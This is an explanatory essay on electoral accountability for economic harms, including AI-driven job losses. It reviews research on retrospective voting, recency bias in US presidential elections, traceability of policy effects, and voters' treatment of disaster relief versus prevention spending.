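# Will Voters Hold Governments Accountable for Economic Disruption Caused by AI?

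## How elections are supposed to make governments answer for the economy

Electoral accountability is the idea that governments look after their citizens better when those citizens can vote them out. The economy is central to this idea because wages, prices and the search for work affect almost everyone. Political scientists call the person or party in office at the time of an election the incumbent. Much of their research on voting examines when incumbents lose votes because of a bad economy, and whether the threat of losing those votes leads to better policy.

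Economic disruption from artificial intelligence (AI) is a new source of loss for which voters might hold governments accountable. It includes jobs that disappear when employers give the work to software, fewer openings for beginners, lower pay in occupations where software does part of the work, and higher local costs, such as for electricity near the data centers that run AI. Companies make most of the decisions behind these losses, and governments are involved less directly. They can regulate the technology, tax it, leave it alone, or pay compensation, which makes up workers' losses afterward through policies such as unemployment insurance or income support. To work out who bears the losses, researchers measure exposure, which is how strongly a shock such as import competition, robots or AI affects a place or an occupation.

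### Voting on the record

Retrospective voting means rewarding or punishing incumbents for what happened while they were in office. In the basic version described in Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier's (2000) review, citizens support the government when the economy does well and oppose it when the economy does badly.

Three American works gave the idea its modern form, and Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for Realists*, retell their history before criticizing them. V. O. Key's *The Responsible Electorate* (1966) came out when survey researchers had described voters as poorly informed and loyal to a party mostly out of habit. Key answered that "voters are not fools". He studied people who switched parties between one presidential election and the next, and described the electorate as "an appraiser of past events, past performance, and past actions". Gerald Kramer's 1971 article studied whole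 elections instead of individual voters, relating the vote for Congress from 1896 to 1964 to income, inflation and unemployment. The survey *Voting and the Macroeconomy* ranks the article as the landmark of modern research on the subject.

Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) argues that voters need to know little to judge a government. Citizens "need only calculate the changes in their own welfare", he wrote. If people have lost their jobs in a recession or polluters have fouled the water, voters can see that something is wrong and act on it without knowing any policy in detail. Fiorina called the result "rough justice".

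These writers disagreed about why the past should matter to voters. According to reading notes on Wikisum, an archive built by political science graduate students, Key's voters care about results for their own sake, while the economist Anthony Downs had treated the past as an easy way to guess what a party would do next. Fiorina takes a position between the two, in which voters care about their future welfare and use past results to estimate it.

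In theory, elections discipline politicians in office and replace bad ones. Matsusaka (2025) makes a similar distinction between accountability and selection theories of elections. In accountability theories, elections reward and punish politicians, which gives those who want another term a reason to work for voters. In selection theories, voters choose representatives who share their preferences, and good representation comes from having the right people in office.

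The two jobs can conflict. If voters look only to the future and treat a politician's record purely as evidence about what kind of politician he is, they will re-elect a president who neglected a wave of layoffs whenever they think the challenger would be no better. A president who knows this has less reason to address the layoffs. *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting* (2012) makes the general argument that voters who concentrate on selection cannot credibly threaten punishment. To keep the threat credible, voters must sometimes remove an incumbent even though they expect little from the replacement.

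Achen and Bartels accept that the theory has appeal, since voters can play their part with little information and politicians keep the freedom to choose the means. But they argue that Fiorina's calculation is harder than it looks. A recession destroys jobs, but it may not be the president's fault, and voters who punish him anyway may be acting no more sensibly than someone who kicks the dog after a bad day at work. People can also misjudge how their own welfare has changed. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, add that so many factors shape a national economy that a link between growth and votes is hard to interpret as accountability. The theory therefore needs a more careful account of how a harm leads to a lost vote.

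### Four conditions and a formula

An incumbent loses votes over a harm when voters notice it, attribute it to the government, still give it weight on election day and have an alternative to vote for. A 2013 model by Healy and Malhotra similarly divides the process into observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation, the step at which a judgment becomes a vote. Moffett's *Identification of an Upper Bound for Retrospective Voting* uses this model to sort the literature.

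Three of the conditions fit into a simple piece of bookkeeping:

V = a + b · Σₜ (wₜ · rₜ · xₜ)

V is the incumbent's share of the vote. The constant a is the share the incumbent would get if voters had noticed no change, and it reflects party loyalty and everything else outside the economy. The sum runs over the periods t of the term, such as years or quarters. In each period, xₜ is the change voters notice, negative for a harm; rₜ is the share of responsibility they assign to the government, between 0 and 1; and wₜ is the weight they give the period. The weights add up to 1. The number b converts the sum into vote share.

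xₜ depends on what people perceive. If a fall in hiring appears in national statistics but nobody connects it with their own search for work, xₜ is close to zero.

rₜ also depends on perception. Attribution is a voter's judgment about who or what caused an outcome, and how much of it is the government's doing. Voters may overestimate or underestimate the government's part. They may hold it responsible for events that nobody controls, as discussed in the case of disaster spending. They may also misattribute a harm, blaming something other than its main cause, as when workers blame imports for jobs lost to machines. Institutions affect rₜ through clarity of responsibility, which is how plainly a political system shows which party or office controls a policy. Where several parties govern together, voters have to guess how much power each one has, and Duch (2013) argues that they use rules of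 thumb to turn seats and cabinet posts into shares of responsibility. Low clarity also leaves room for partisanship. Moffett reasons that if nobody can tell who runs the economy, each voter can blame whichever politician he already disliked, whereas a voter who knows who is in charge would have to deny the bad news itself to avoid blaming a politician he likes.

The weights wₜ would all be equal if voters judged the whole term evenly. Recency bias, also called myopic voting, means giving the last months before an election more weight than the earlier years. A harm also competes with a voter's other concerns on election day. Salience is how much an issue counts in a voter's choice, not what the voter thinks about it. In a formula for one issue alone, b includes salience. A voter may be certain that the government mishandled AI and still choose on the basis of immigration or abortion.

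Suppose a is 50 percent, b is 2, and a region loses 3 percent of its income in each year of a four-year term. If voters notice the whole loss, weigh the years equally (0.25 each) and hold the government half responsible, the sum is 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. The incumbent gets 50 − 3 = 47 percent and probably loses office. If voters instead hold the government only 5 percent responsible, the incumbent gets 49.7 percent. The result is the same if they hold the government half responsible but notice only a tenth of the loss.

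Timing can have as large an effect. If the entire loss of 12 percent falls in the first year, and that year has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.25, the incumbent gets about 49.8 percent of the vote. The government escapes being held accountable even though the region is as badly off as before.

This happens because the three quantities multiply. If rₜ is zero, the government loses no votes over a harm, however angry voters are about it. If voters notice half of a harm and assign half the responsibility they might have, the government loses a quarter of the votes it otherwise would.

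The fourth condition, which is not part of the formula, is that voters need someone else to turn to before they can reward or punish in any meaningful way, an observation Moffett cites from Sanders and Carey (2002). This condition fails when a dominant party has no serious rival. It can also fail when the party that mismanaged a problem is the only one talking about it, because voters who care about the problem then drift back to that party, a point Moffett takes from work by Indriðason and colleagues. If the main parties have the same AI policy, voters can punish the government by replacing it, but the policy will stay the same.

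### Traceability, and politicians who look ahead

The weakest term for many economic harms is rₜ, and R. Douglas Arnold, an American political scientist, explained why in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). His key idea is traceability, which is how easily a voter can trace an outcome to a particular government decision and a particular politician. *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* (Hamel 2024) sets out three conditions for it. First, the policy's effects must be visible. Voters notice a lost job or a new tax, but not a loaf of bread that costs a few cents less. Second, voters must see the government as the cause of the effect. Third, they must be able to connect the government's action to a specific politician or party, which they can't do if both parties backed the policy.

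Voters can more easily see that a government caused an effect when there are fewer steps between the two. Hamel illustrates this with two American job programs of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired unemployed people itself and paid them with US Treasury checks. The Public Works Administration gave money to private construction firms, which did the hiring and paid the wages. Workers in both programs owed their jobs to the same president, but only the first group's paychecks showed that the government was behind their jobs.

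The chain from a government to a job lost to AI is longer than either. A legislature leaves a technology unregulated, a company develops a product, an employer buys it, and a manager decides some months later not to fill a vacancy. *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), a chapter-by-chapter summary of Arnold's book, describes voters tracing an effect back to a government action and then to their representative's own contribution, such as a recorded vote. When the legislature did not act, voters have hardly anything to trace, since a bill that never reached the floor has no recorded vote.

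Arnold also argued that whether people notice an effect depends on its magnitude, timing and proximity, and on the presence of an instigator, according to the notes in Wikisum's *Arnold*. Effects that follow a decision quickly are easier to notice than those that arrive after several intermediate steps. Proximity matters because people become aware of a recession when a neighbor loses his job. An instigator tells the public what it has at stake, as Ralph Nader did for the safety of consumer products.

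Elections could also steer policy before any harm arrives or any voter changes his mind, because legislators anticipate what an instigator might do. Most theories of representation start from the opinions that voters already hold. Arnold, in *The Logic of Congressional Action*, argues that legislators also respond to potential preferences, the opinions that inattentive citizens would form if somebody drew their attention to an issue. A legislator deciding how to vote therefore imagines a future campaign in which an opponent links that vote to its consequences, and he votes differently if the prospect is frightening enough. Applied to AI, this would mean that a legislator might support safeguards for workers, or oppose a tax break for a data center, because he fears that a future opponent would use the opposite vote against him.

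How far this can go depends again on traceability, which politicians can partly control. Leaders who want to impose visible costs can delegate the unpleasant decision to the president, negotiate behind closed doors, avoid recorded votes or bury the measure in an omnibus bill, a large package that legislators must accept or reject whole. Legislators also have more to fear from a law that hurts people than from the lack of a law that would have helped them. For example, according to the chapter on energy in *R. Douglas Arnold*, American consumers could have had lower prices if Congress had deregulated early, but they did not notice the missed opportunity. Removing price controls later threatened them with increases that they would certainly have noticed.

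Egan and Prior (2023) argue in *Logic with Polarized Parties, Changing Media, and Motivated Reasoners* that Arnold's theory needs significant modification because, since 1990, voters have come to tie incumbents more tightly to their parties, get less information about incumbents and policy outcomes, and do more motivated reasoning, which means reasoning toward the conclusion they would like to reach. All three changes seem to weaken the imagined advertisement. For example, a legislator whose supporters will forgive almost anything from a member of their party can worry less about any one vote he casts.

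### Why diffuse and delayed harms are hard cases

AI could cause diffuse harms, which are losses spread so thinly over many people that few have a strong reason to organize against them. It could also cause delayed harms, which arrive long after the decisions that caused them, often under a different government. Each kind of harm makes all four conditions harder to meet.

When harm is spread thinly across many people, xₜ stays small for each person. A graduate who takes eleven months to find work instead of six knows that the search was long, but cannot see the openings that employers never advertised. Healy and Malhotra describe a related difficulty with government spending on disaster preparedness, since people cannot observe how much worse things would have been without it. Voters likewise miss harm that a government could have prevented, because they cannot observe what would have happened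 if it had acted.

Delay mostly makes it harder for voters to attribute a loss to the right politicians. By the time the loss arrives, the politicians who made the decision may have retired, and voters assign rₜ to whoever is in office. The old government escapes blame and the new one is blamed for something it inherited, so neither learns to be careful. A long delay also leaves time for other explanations to emerge, such as a recession, a trade dispute or a badly run company, and voters put part of the blame on those.

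The weight voters give to economic harm depends on when it happens. A loss that grows steadily through a term is still there in the election year, so recency bias need not erase it. A burst of layoffs in the first year, followed by calm, is much easier to forget. Harm that begins after the election gets no weight in that election unless voters foresee it. Harm is also less salient when it is spread thinly, because an issue that hurts each voter a little rarely decides anyone's vote.

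Voters may also lack an alternative, because parties tend to take up causes that have organized supporters, and a thinly spread loss produces few of them. If the loss comes long after the decision that caused it, the opposition may be the party that made that decision.

Some effects of AI are concentrated and immediate. A data center is in one place, a local board usually has to approve it, and neighbors can attend the meeting. When a company closes an office in a small town and cites AI as the reason, the harm is visible, but that alone does not link it to any politician.

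Most of the cases that follow test one condition at a time. US presidential elections show how voters weigh the years of a term, and disaster spending shows how they treat prevention compared with relief. Inflation, which affects the prices everybody pays, tests whether voters notice economic changes. Imports from China, the General Motors plant closures and industrial robots mainly test whom voters blame. The parties' positions on AI and work determine whether voters have an alternative. The job losses of 2023 to 2026 and the votes on data centers test all four conditions at once.

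## US presidential elections and the election-year economy

If voters gave every year of a president's term equal weight, layoffs in the first year would lose him as many votes as the same layoffs in the fourth. US presidential elections are a good test of this because terms have a fixed length and quarterly data on people's incomes go back to 1947. In the formula for the incumbent's vote, the way the weights wₜ vary across the term measures recency bias. Scholars who have studied nearly the same elections disagree about how large this bias is, partly because there were only sixteen elections between 1952 and 2012.

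### Six months against the whole term

Achen and Bartels measured the economy by real disposable personal income per person, meaning income after taxes, including government transfers and adjusted for inflation. They numbered the quarters of a presidential term from 1, when the president takes office, to 16, the last quarter of the election year. They tried to predict the incumbent party's popular-vote margin from income growth, and accounted for how parties tend to lose support the longer they hold the White House.

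Their long measure was growth from quarter 3 to quarter 15 of the president's term. It leaves out the first months, when the economy still reflects the previous president's policies, and the last quarter, most of which comes after the vote. Each percentage point of growth added about 1.4 points to the incumbent's margin, and the average prediction error was 7.4 points. Their short measure was growth in quarters 14 and 15, the six months before the election. Each percentage point of growth added 6.4 points to the margin, and the average error fell to 4.8 points. When they put recent and earlier growth into the same equation, the effect of recent growth did not shrink, while the effect of earlier growth was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero.

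The short measure gives sensible results for particular elections. It predicts that a first-term president seeking re-election in a boom will win by 18 to 23 points, and Lyndon Johnson in 1964, Richard Nixon in 1972 and Ronald Reagan in 1984 all won by margins in that range. Jimmy Carter, who ran during the recession of 1980, was predicted to lose by about 3 points and lost by 10. The finding does not depend on any single election. When Achen and Bartels dropped each one in turn, the effect of a point of growth stayed between 5.5 and 6.7.

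Voters probably remember more than the last six months, though. When Achen and Bartels estimated the effect of each year separately, a point of growth in the election year added 3.3 points to the margin and a point in the third year added 2.5. Growth in the second year had no effect, and the estimate for the first year was negative. Including the third year improved their predictions only a little, but growth in that year does seem to matter. Achen, writing alone, also mentions occasional evidence that voters give a little weight to the change two years back.

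Sixteen elections are too few to settle much on their own, but local data show a similar pattern. *Accountability for the Local Economy at All Levels of Government* compares county economies with election results from 1969 to 2018 and finds that wage growth before the election year had little or no effect on federal and state elections.

Achen and Bartels found that income growth in one quarter barely predicts growth in the next, so voters who look only at recent months learn almost nothing about future growth. Growth over any two quarters is also a poor guide to a president's whole record, since more than 80 percent of the variation in overall performance is unrelated to it. Achen and Bartels estimate that voters who judge this way pick the better economic manager less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

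### How fast memory fades

Douglas Hibbs, an economist, disagrees with the idea that voters forget most of the term. In his model every quarter since the inauguration counts, but each counts somewhat less than the quarter after it. If j is the number of quarters before the vote, a quarter gets a weight proportional to λ^j, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1:

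wⱼ = λ^j / (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^15)

V = a + b · Σⱼ (wⱼ · gⱼ)

Here gⱼ is income growth in that quarter at an annual rate, and b now includes the share of responsibility that voters assign to the government. If λ is 1, voters weigh the whole term evenly. If λ is 0.5, each quarter counts half as much as the next one. The last year's share of the weight is (1 − λ⁴) / (1 − λ¹⁶), and the first year's share is λ¹² times that. Hibbs himself used fifteen quarters, but sixteen divide evenly into four years:

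| λ | First year | Second year | Third year | Election year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.954 | 18% | 22% | 27% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 0.76 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

Small differences in λ have large effects because they compound over sixteen quarters. A voter with a λ of 0.9 still gives the first year a little weight, while a voter with a λ of 0.5 gives it almost none.

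Researchers have estimated values across most of this range. Hibbs put λ at 0.80 in 1982, 0.954 in 2000 and 0.90 in 2012, according to Achen and Bartels's list. Other scholars using his kind of equation got values from 0.53 to 0.82, and Achen and Bartels got 0.76 from their own data.

Suppose a wave of layoffs lowers national income growth by one percentage point for a year. In *Voting and the Macroeconomy*, Hibbs reports that an extra point of growth sustained through the whole term adds about 4 points to the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote. With that figure held fixed, the effect of the layoffs depends on λ, the weight voters give each quarter's growth relative to the next quarter's. If λ is 0.9, the incumbent party loses 1.7 points when the layoffs come in the election year and 0.5 points when they come in the first year of the term. If λ is 0.5, it loses 3.75 points for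 layoffs in the election year and about nine votes in every million for layoffs in the first year.

These calculations use changes in income, so the incumbent gains votes from a recovery even when it only makes up for earlier damage. If growth falls by a point in the first year and rises by a point in the fourth, incomes end up roughly where they would have been anyway, after two or three years of being lower. The incumbent still gains 1.2 points if λ is 0.9 and almost 3.75 points if it is 0.5.

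Hibbs set out the best-known version of his model in *Bread and Peace Voting in U.S. Presidential Elections* (2000). It has only two variables, income growth and American deaths in the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Income growth explained about 90 percent of the variation in the vote in elections without a war. Every thousand combat deaths reduced the vote for the president's party by 0.37 points. Hibbs estimated that Korea reduced the Democratic vote by around 11 points in 1952, and that Vietnam did the same in 1968. He tried 22 variations on the model and none improved it. In *Obama's Reelection Prospects under "Bread and Peace" Voting* (2012), Hibbs concluded that postwar presidential elections are referendums on the incumbent party's four-year record.

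Achen and Bartels tested this by adding growth in the last six months to a model with Hibbs's weighted average. The weighted average had a large effect on the vote by itself, but the effect disappeared once they added recent growth. But they set λ at 0.9 when 0.76 fit their data better, so the test is stronger evidence against slow fading of the weight on earlier growth than against any fading.

Hibbs's forecast for 2012 was also wrong. Reason magazine's *"Bread and Peace" Model Predicts Obama Loss* reported that he expected Barack Obama to get 47.2 percent of the vote, and that incomes would have had to grow at more than 6 percent after the middle of the year for Obama to have a decent chance. Obama won with about 52 percent of the two-party vote. One bad forecast isn't decisive, and forecasting an election is harder than fitting a formula to past ones, as Achen and Bartels did. But together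 with the county data, it makes the high values of λ look unlikely. A value around 0.76, which gives the first year of a term a fortieth of the total weight, seems closer to how voters behave.

### Why voters weigh the end so heavily

Because researchers control what people see in an experiment, they can test whether voters forget the early years of a term or choose to ignore them, which election results can't show. In games run by Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012), an "allocator" stood in for the incumbent and paid the players over several rounds. The players then decided whether to keep their allocator or take a new one. They earned real money, so it was in their interest to count every past payment equally, and the researchers told them so.

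Achen and Bartels summarize three kinds of mistake that players made. Players gave too much weight to recent payments, especially when they learned only late in the game that they would have to choose. They let an unrelated lottery that had changed their winnings affect how they judged the allocator. A message urging them to think about recent performance also made them neglect earlier performance. The games involved small sums of money, not players' jobs or mortgages, but recency bias appeared even without parties, news coverage or campaign advertising.

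Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, surveyed people to find out whether voters are aware of the bias. Respondents said that when they judge a president's economic performance, they give roughly equal attention to all four years, with a little extra for the recent ones. Healy and Lenz concluded that voters intend to judge presidents on total growth over the term but fail to do so.

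Healy and Lenz showed people graphs of the economy in each year of a presidential term, without naming the president, and asked them to rate it. One graph showed the economy under Carter and another showed it during Bill Clinton's first term. Carter's economy had higher total growth, but people consistently rated Clinton's much higher. Across all the economies tested, ratings followed performance in the fourth year. Forgetting can't explain this, since participants could see all four years on the graph.

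Their explanation comes from psychology. People often replace a slightly difficult judgment with an easier one without noticing. For example, patients who had an extra spell of mild pain at the end of a colonoscopy remembered the whole procedure as less painful. To assess four years of the economy, voters have to add up numbers they have probably never seen, because the news reports the latest month's jobs figures and hardly ever total growth since the inauguration. So they judge by the latest news instead.

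Lenz looked for the same substitution in the real election of 2012. In a YouGov (2012) poll, he asked people to rate the national economy since 2008, and then in 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days", on a four-point scale. A one-point better rating of the economy "these days" went with a 0.44-point better rating of the whole period, while a one-point better rating of 2011 went with a 0.15-point better rating. Lenz cautions that some people may have taken "these days" to cover much of Obama's term, and that their overall opinion may have shaped their view of the present instead of the reverse. The result held after he controlled for party and approval of Obama.

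Voters may judge presidents by election-year growth because growth over the whole term is hard to find. When Healy and Lenz showed participants cumulative growth, the participants stopped giving the election year extra weight. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, recommends that the government and the news media report total growth over a president's term alongside the yearly figures. This would cost little and is worth trying, but it would probably help less in an election than in the experiment. The participants had no reason to defend a president because they did not know which one they were rating. In a campaign, each party would choose the starting date that suited it, and voters would see the total once, among many other numbers.

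### Evidence for a longer memory

Other scholars doubt that voters are this shortsighted. Hellwig (2016), drawing on *More Misinformed than Myopic*, reports that voters are no more likely to rely on the past few months than on the entire record. He warned Hillary Clinton's campaign that it could not count on voters to forget the weaker early years of Obama's economy. Christopher Wlezien (2015) and Dieter Stiers and colleagues (2020) also argue that voters take in economic information from before the election year more continuously than the myopic account implies.

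Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measure. Voters may forget the income figures from a president's second year but keep the opinion of the president they formed then. Studies that follow opinions would then find longer memories than studies that relate national growth to national votes. The truth may also lie in between, with voters remembering about half the term, since Achen and Bartels's own estimates show a third-year effect.

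Voters may also remember high points, whenever they occur. Under what psychologists call the peak-end rule, people judge an experience by its most intense moment and how it ended. Sebastian Galiani and colleagues (2019) found some direct evidence of this in Honduras, where they studied cash payments to poor households before the 2013 presidential election. Households whose largest and last payments were bigger were more likely to vote and to support the incumbent party, regardless of the total they received.

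Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Economic voting behavior*, applied the rule to 595 elections in 70 countries between 1960 and 2020. For each government, they took the highest annual growth of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output) during its term, and growth in its final year. Each extra percentage point of growth in the best year was associated with about one extra percentage point of vote share. Final-year growth had a much smaller effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

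They call this a peak-end rule because the average of the best and final years had a clear effect, of 1.2 to 1.4 points in their basic estimates. But that is close to the sum of the two years' separate effects, and most of that sum comes from the best year. Their results are therefore good evidence that voters remember a boom but weak evidence that they remember the final year.

To check that a third factor wasn't driving both growth and votes, Shen and colleagues isolated the growth that came from world oil prices and American interest rates. The effect rose to between 3.3 and 5.4 points, which is surprisingly large. The result also means that voters were rewarding governments for growth that those governments had little to do with.

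The idea that voters remember booms is hard to reconcile with the American finding that growth in the first two years of a term wins no votes. The rule may differ between countries, since Shen and colleagues found a stronger effect in countries with less education. Their numbers are also hard to compare with a presidential popular vote because they counted seats instead of votes in parliamentary systems.

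### Slow losses and well-timed good news

Even if voters give more weight to recent years, they can still punish an incumbent for a loss that builds slowly. Under Hibbs's weights, if the same one-point loss of income arrives at a quarter of a point a year for four years, the incumbent loses 1 point of the vote whatever λ is, because every year is alike. If the loss accelerates, from a tenth of a point in the first year to four tenths in the fourth, the incumbent loses 1.2 points when λ is 0.9 and 1.6 when it is 0.5, so voters with shorter memories punish a worsening trend more.

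This arithmetic depends on voters noticing the loss, but the annual rate of income growth often swings by five points from one quarter to the next, which would hide a loss of a quarter of a point a year. Over twelve years the loss would add up to about 3 percent of income, but each election covers only one term, and voters judging the latest changes would never judge the total. If memorable booms count as much as Shen and colleagues believe, one very good year could outweigh several years of slow decline.

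Achen and Bartels found that income per person predicts votes better than GDP does. But if AI raises output without raising pay, even income per person may not reflect how most workers are doing, because it includes the incomes of people who own shares in AI companies. It can rise while most workers' incomes fall, and sixteen national elections can't show how voters would react to that.

Voters' short memories give incumbents a reason to stimulate the economy before elections, a pattern economists call a political business cycle. Presidents cannot easily speed up the whole economy on schedule, but they can raise people's incomes quickly through tax cuts and transfer payments. Achen and Bartels calculate that between 1949 and 2012, income per person grew by an average of 2.9 percent in presidential election years and 1.9 percent in other years. GDP growth showed no such increase in election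 years.

Nixon is the standard example of a president who tried to improve the economy before an election. He blamed his narrow defeat in 1960 partly on unemployment, after the number of unemployed rose by 452,000 that October. Before the 1972 election, his administration influenced the money supply through Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and adjusted the dates on which Social Security increases and payroll taxes took effect. Achen and Bartels estimate that the gap between election-year growth and his overall record added 7 or 8 points to his winning margin. Some of this was luck. Carter was unlucky in the timing of the 1980 recession, which they estimate took 10 or 11 points from him, more than enough to lose him the election.

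Evidence for the cycle is less consistent in other measures, such as unemployment and inflation, and Achen and Bartels acknowledge that it is hard to detect in short series with few elections. They find that good timing added an average of 1.5 points to the margin of presidents seeking re-election, while bad timing reduced the margin of candidates hoping to succeed a retiring president by about 0.7 points.

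A good economy before an election sometimes worsens afterward. In Turkey, prices rose by 17 percent in the six months before the November 1987 elections and by 48 percent in the six months after them.

Governments can time compensation for lost jobs, as they can other transfer payments. If recent income affects votes as much as most of these estimates imply, a president who ignored layoffs for two years and then sent out checks in the summer before the election would win more votes than one who spent the same money when people lost their jobs.

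## Disaster spending in the United States: prevention and relief

A government can send out checks after a wave of layoffs, when people have already felt the loss, or spend money earlier to make the loss smaller. If it spends earlier, it needs voters to reward it for losses that didn't happen. Evidence from natural disasters shows how voters respond to both kinds of spending, because the US federal government pays for both and records which counties received the money.

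### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra combined those accounts with disaster damage and presidential election results for more than 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004. They defined relief as government payments after a disaster, such as money for farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness covered flood control, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. Their equations include county and year fixed effects, so they compare each county with itself in other elections, after removing effects shared by the whole country in a given year. A county's usual party loyalty or location on a hurricane-prone coast therefore can't produce the result.

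Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and most of the estimates were slightly negative.

Yet preparedness saved a lot of money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within a single four-year cycle. A flood wall keeps working after that, although it wears out and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. With 4 percent interest and 6 percent depreciation a year, each cycle's savings are worth about two thirds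 as much as the previous cycle's, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar spent. These are averages for the projects the government chose to carry out, and additional projects would probably save less.

From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. In the three years before the 2004 election, it spent 1 cent, or 5 cents counting the firefighting grants that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief spending than other counties, but no more preparedness spending.

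Votes may not fully explain this. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had turned toward relief partly because of criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. But that criticism was about slow help for victims, so it was political pressure too.

### Why preparedness might go unrewarded

Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations but could test only some. The one with the most support is that people prefer private benefits to public ones. Most relief goes to individuals, while preparedness spending mostly pays for things that a whole community shares. When Healy and Malhotra split relief into these two types, they found that direct payments to individuals won votes, but grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris did not. They couldn't run the same test on preparedness spending, because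 only 0.4 percent of it went to individuals.

Preparedness is also harder to see than relief, since television crews are more likely to film a rescue than a levee inspection. Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't respond even to the largest preparedness projects. This only partly tests the effect of visibility, because large projects can be obscure too and the study had no data on news coverage.

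Voters may also fail to reward preparedness spending because its benefits arrive when someone else is in office. But projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which made up about 45 percent of this spending, won no votes either. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a project can be finished before an election and still not have prevented any damage by then. A levee completed in 2003, for example, may not face a serious flood until 2010.

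The last explanation, mentioned earlier, is that people can't see damage that never happened. Families know how much a relief check helped them, but if their house stayed dry, they don't know whether the levee or the weather was responsible. Healy and Malhotra did not test this explanation. It describes the hardest problem to overcome, because better news coverage would show people the levee but not the flood it prevented.

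Voters showed little sign of the recency bias found in voting on income. Relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the final three years, so forgetfulness doesn't seem to be the problem.

Relief money does not always help the president's party in elections. The government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. News coverage had focused on the botched rescue in the first days, and voters may have formed their opinions then.

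### Voters say they prefer prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure", but they studied votes and did not ask people what they wanted. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) did ask, in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a paper for the *Journal of Politics*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They did not sample randomly, but used quotas and weights to make the samples resemble the population.

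The surveys defined relief as spending after a disaster and prevention as spending before one, and included a warning that more spending might mean higher taxes. In 2021, 69 percent of respondents said the government should put prevention first, and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

People sometimes invent an opinion to please a researcher, so Gilens and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Before mentioning either kind of spending, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about spending on disasters. About 30 percent brought up prevention and 33 percent relief. Later they gave half the sample arguments for prevention first and the other half arguments for relief first. On a scale from 0 to 1, prevention scored 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it, and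 relief scored 0.61 among people who had read only the arguments for relief. After people had read both sets of arguments, the scores fell to 0.72 and 0.55, so the gap hardly changed.

The first survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, which could have raised support for prevention. In 2023 respondents still strongly favored putting prevention first, but support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points, compared with 3 points for relief. Some of the enthusiasm in 2021 probably came from the pandemic.

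To test whether these opinions affected votes, Gilens and colleagues described a governor running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had refused to. Spending on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The share who would "definitely vote for" the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

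They also found 12 state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 devoted only to disaster preparedness. Legislatures had put 11 of these on general election ballots, and voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all legislature-referred measures in general elections over a similar period. With 11 measures, that difference is about one extra approval, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. The comparison therefore supports the modest claim that voters are as willing to pay for prevention as for other things.

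One of the 12 was California's Proposition 1E, a 2006 measure that provided $4.1 billion for flood control. In the last statewide poll, 59.6 percent of those with an opinion supported it, and it passed with 64.3 percent of the vote. Los Angeles County gave it 67 percent, though most of the money was for levees elsewhere. Hurricane Katrina had struck the year before, and the supporters' ballot argument mentioned it. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The two polls worded the question differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

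### How the surveys and the elections fit together

Gilens and colleagues think that voters want prevention and would reward it, but rarely hear about it. That would explain how the surveys and the election results can both be right. In the formula for the incumbent's vote, a new levee wins no votes from people who never hear of it, even if they would have liked it, because they have noticed no change.

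Their governor experiment removes this obstacle and others. Respondents knew who had spent the money and what it was for, but almost nothing else about the governor. In a real campaign, prevention would compete with other issues for voters' attention. Georgia Tech's account of the research, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), presents the ballot measures as evidence that Americans vote for candidates who favor prevention. But the measures were votes on policies, and the only candidates in the study were hypothetical.

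Missing information can't explain everything in the county results either. People know when there has been a storm and can see crews clearing debris from their own street, yet this kind of relief won no votes, while checks did. Relief may have done so poorly in the governor experiment because nobody there received a check. The experiment probably measured which policy people think is wise, and the county study how they respond to money they have received.

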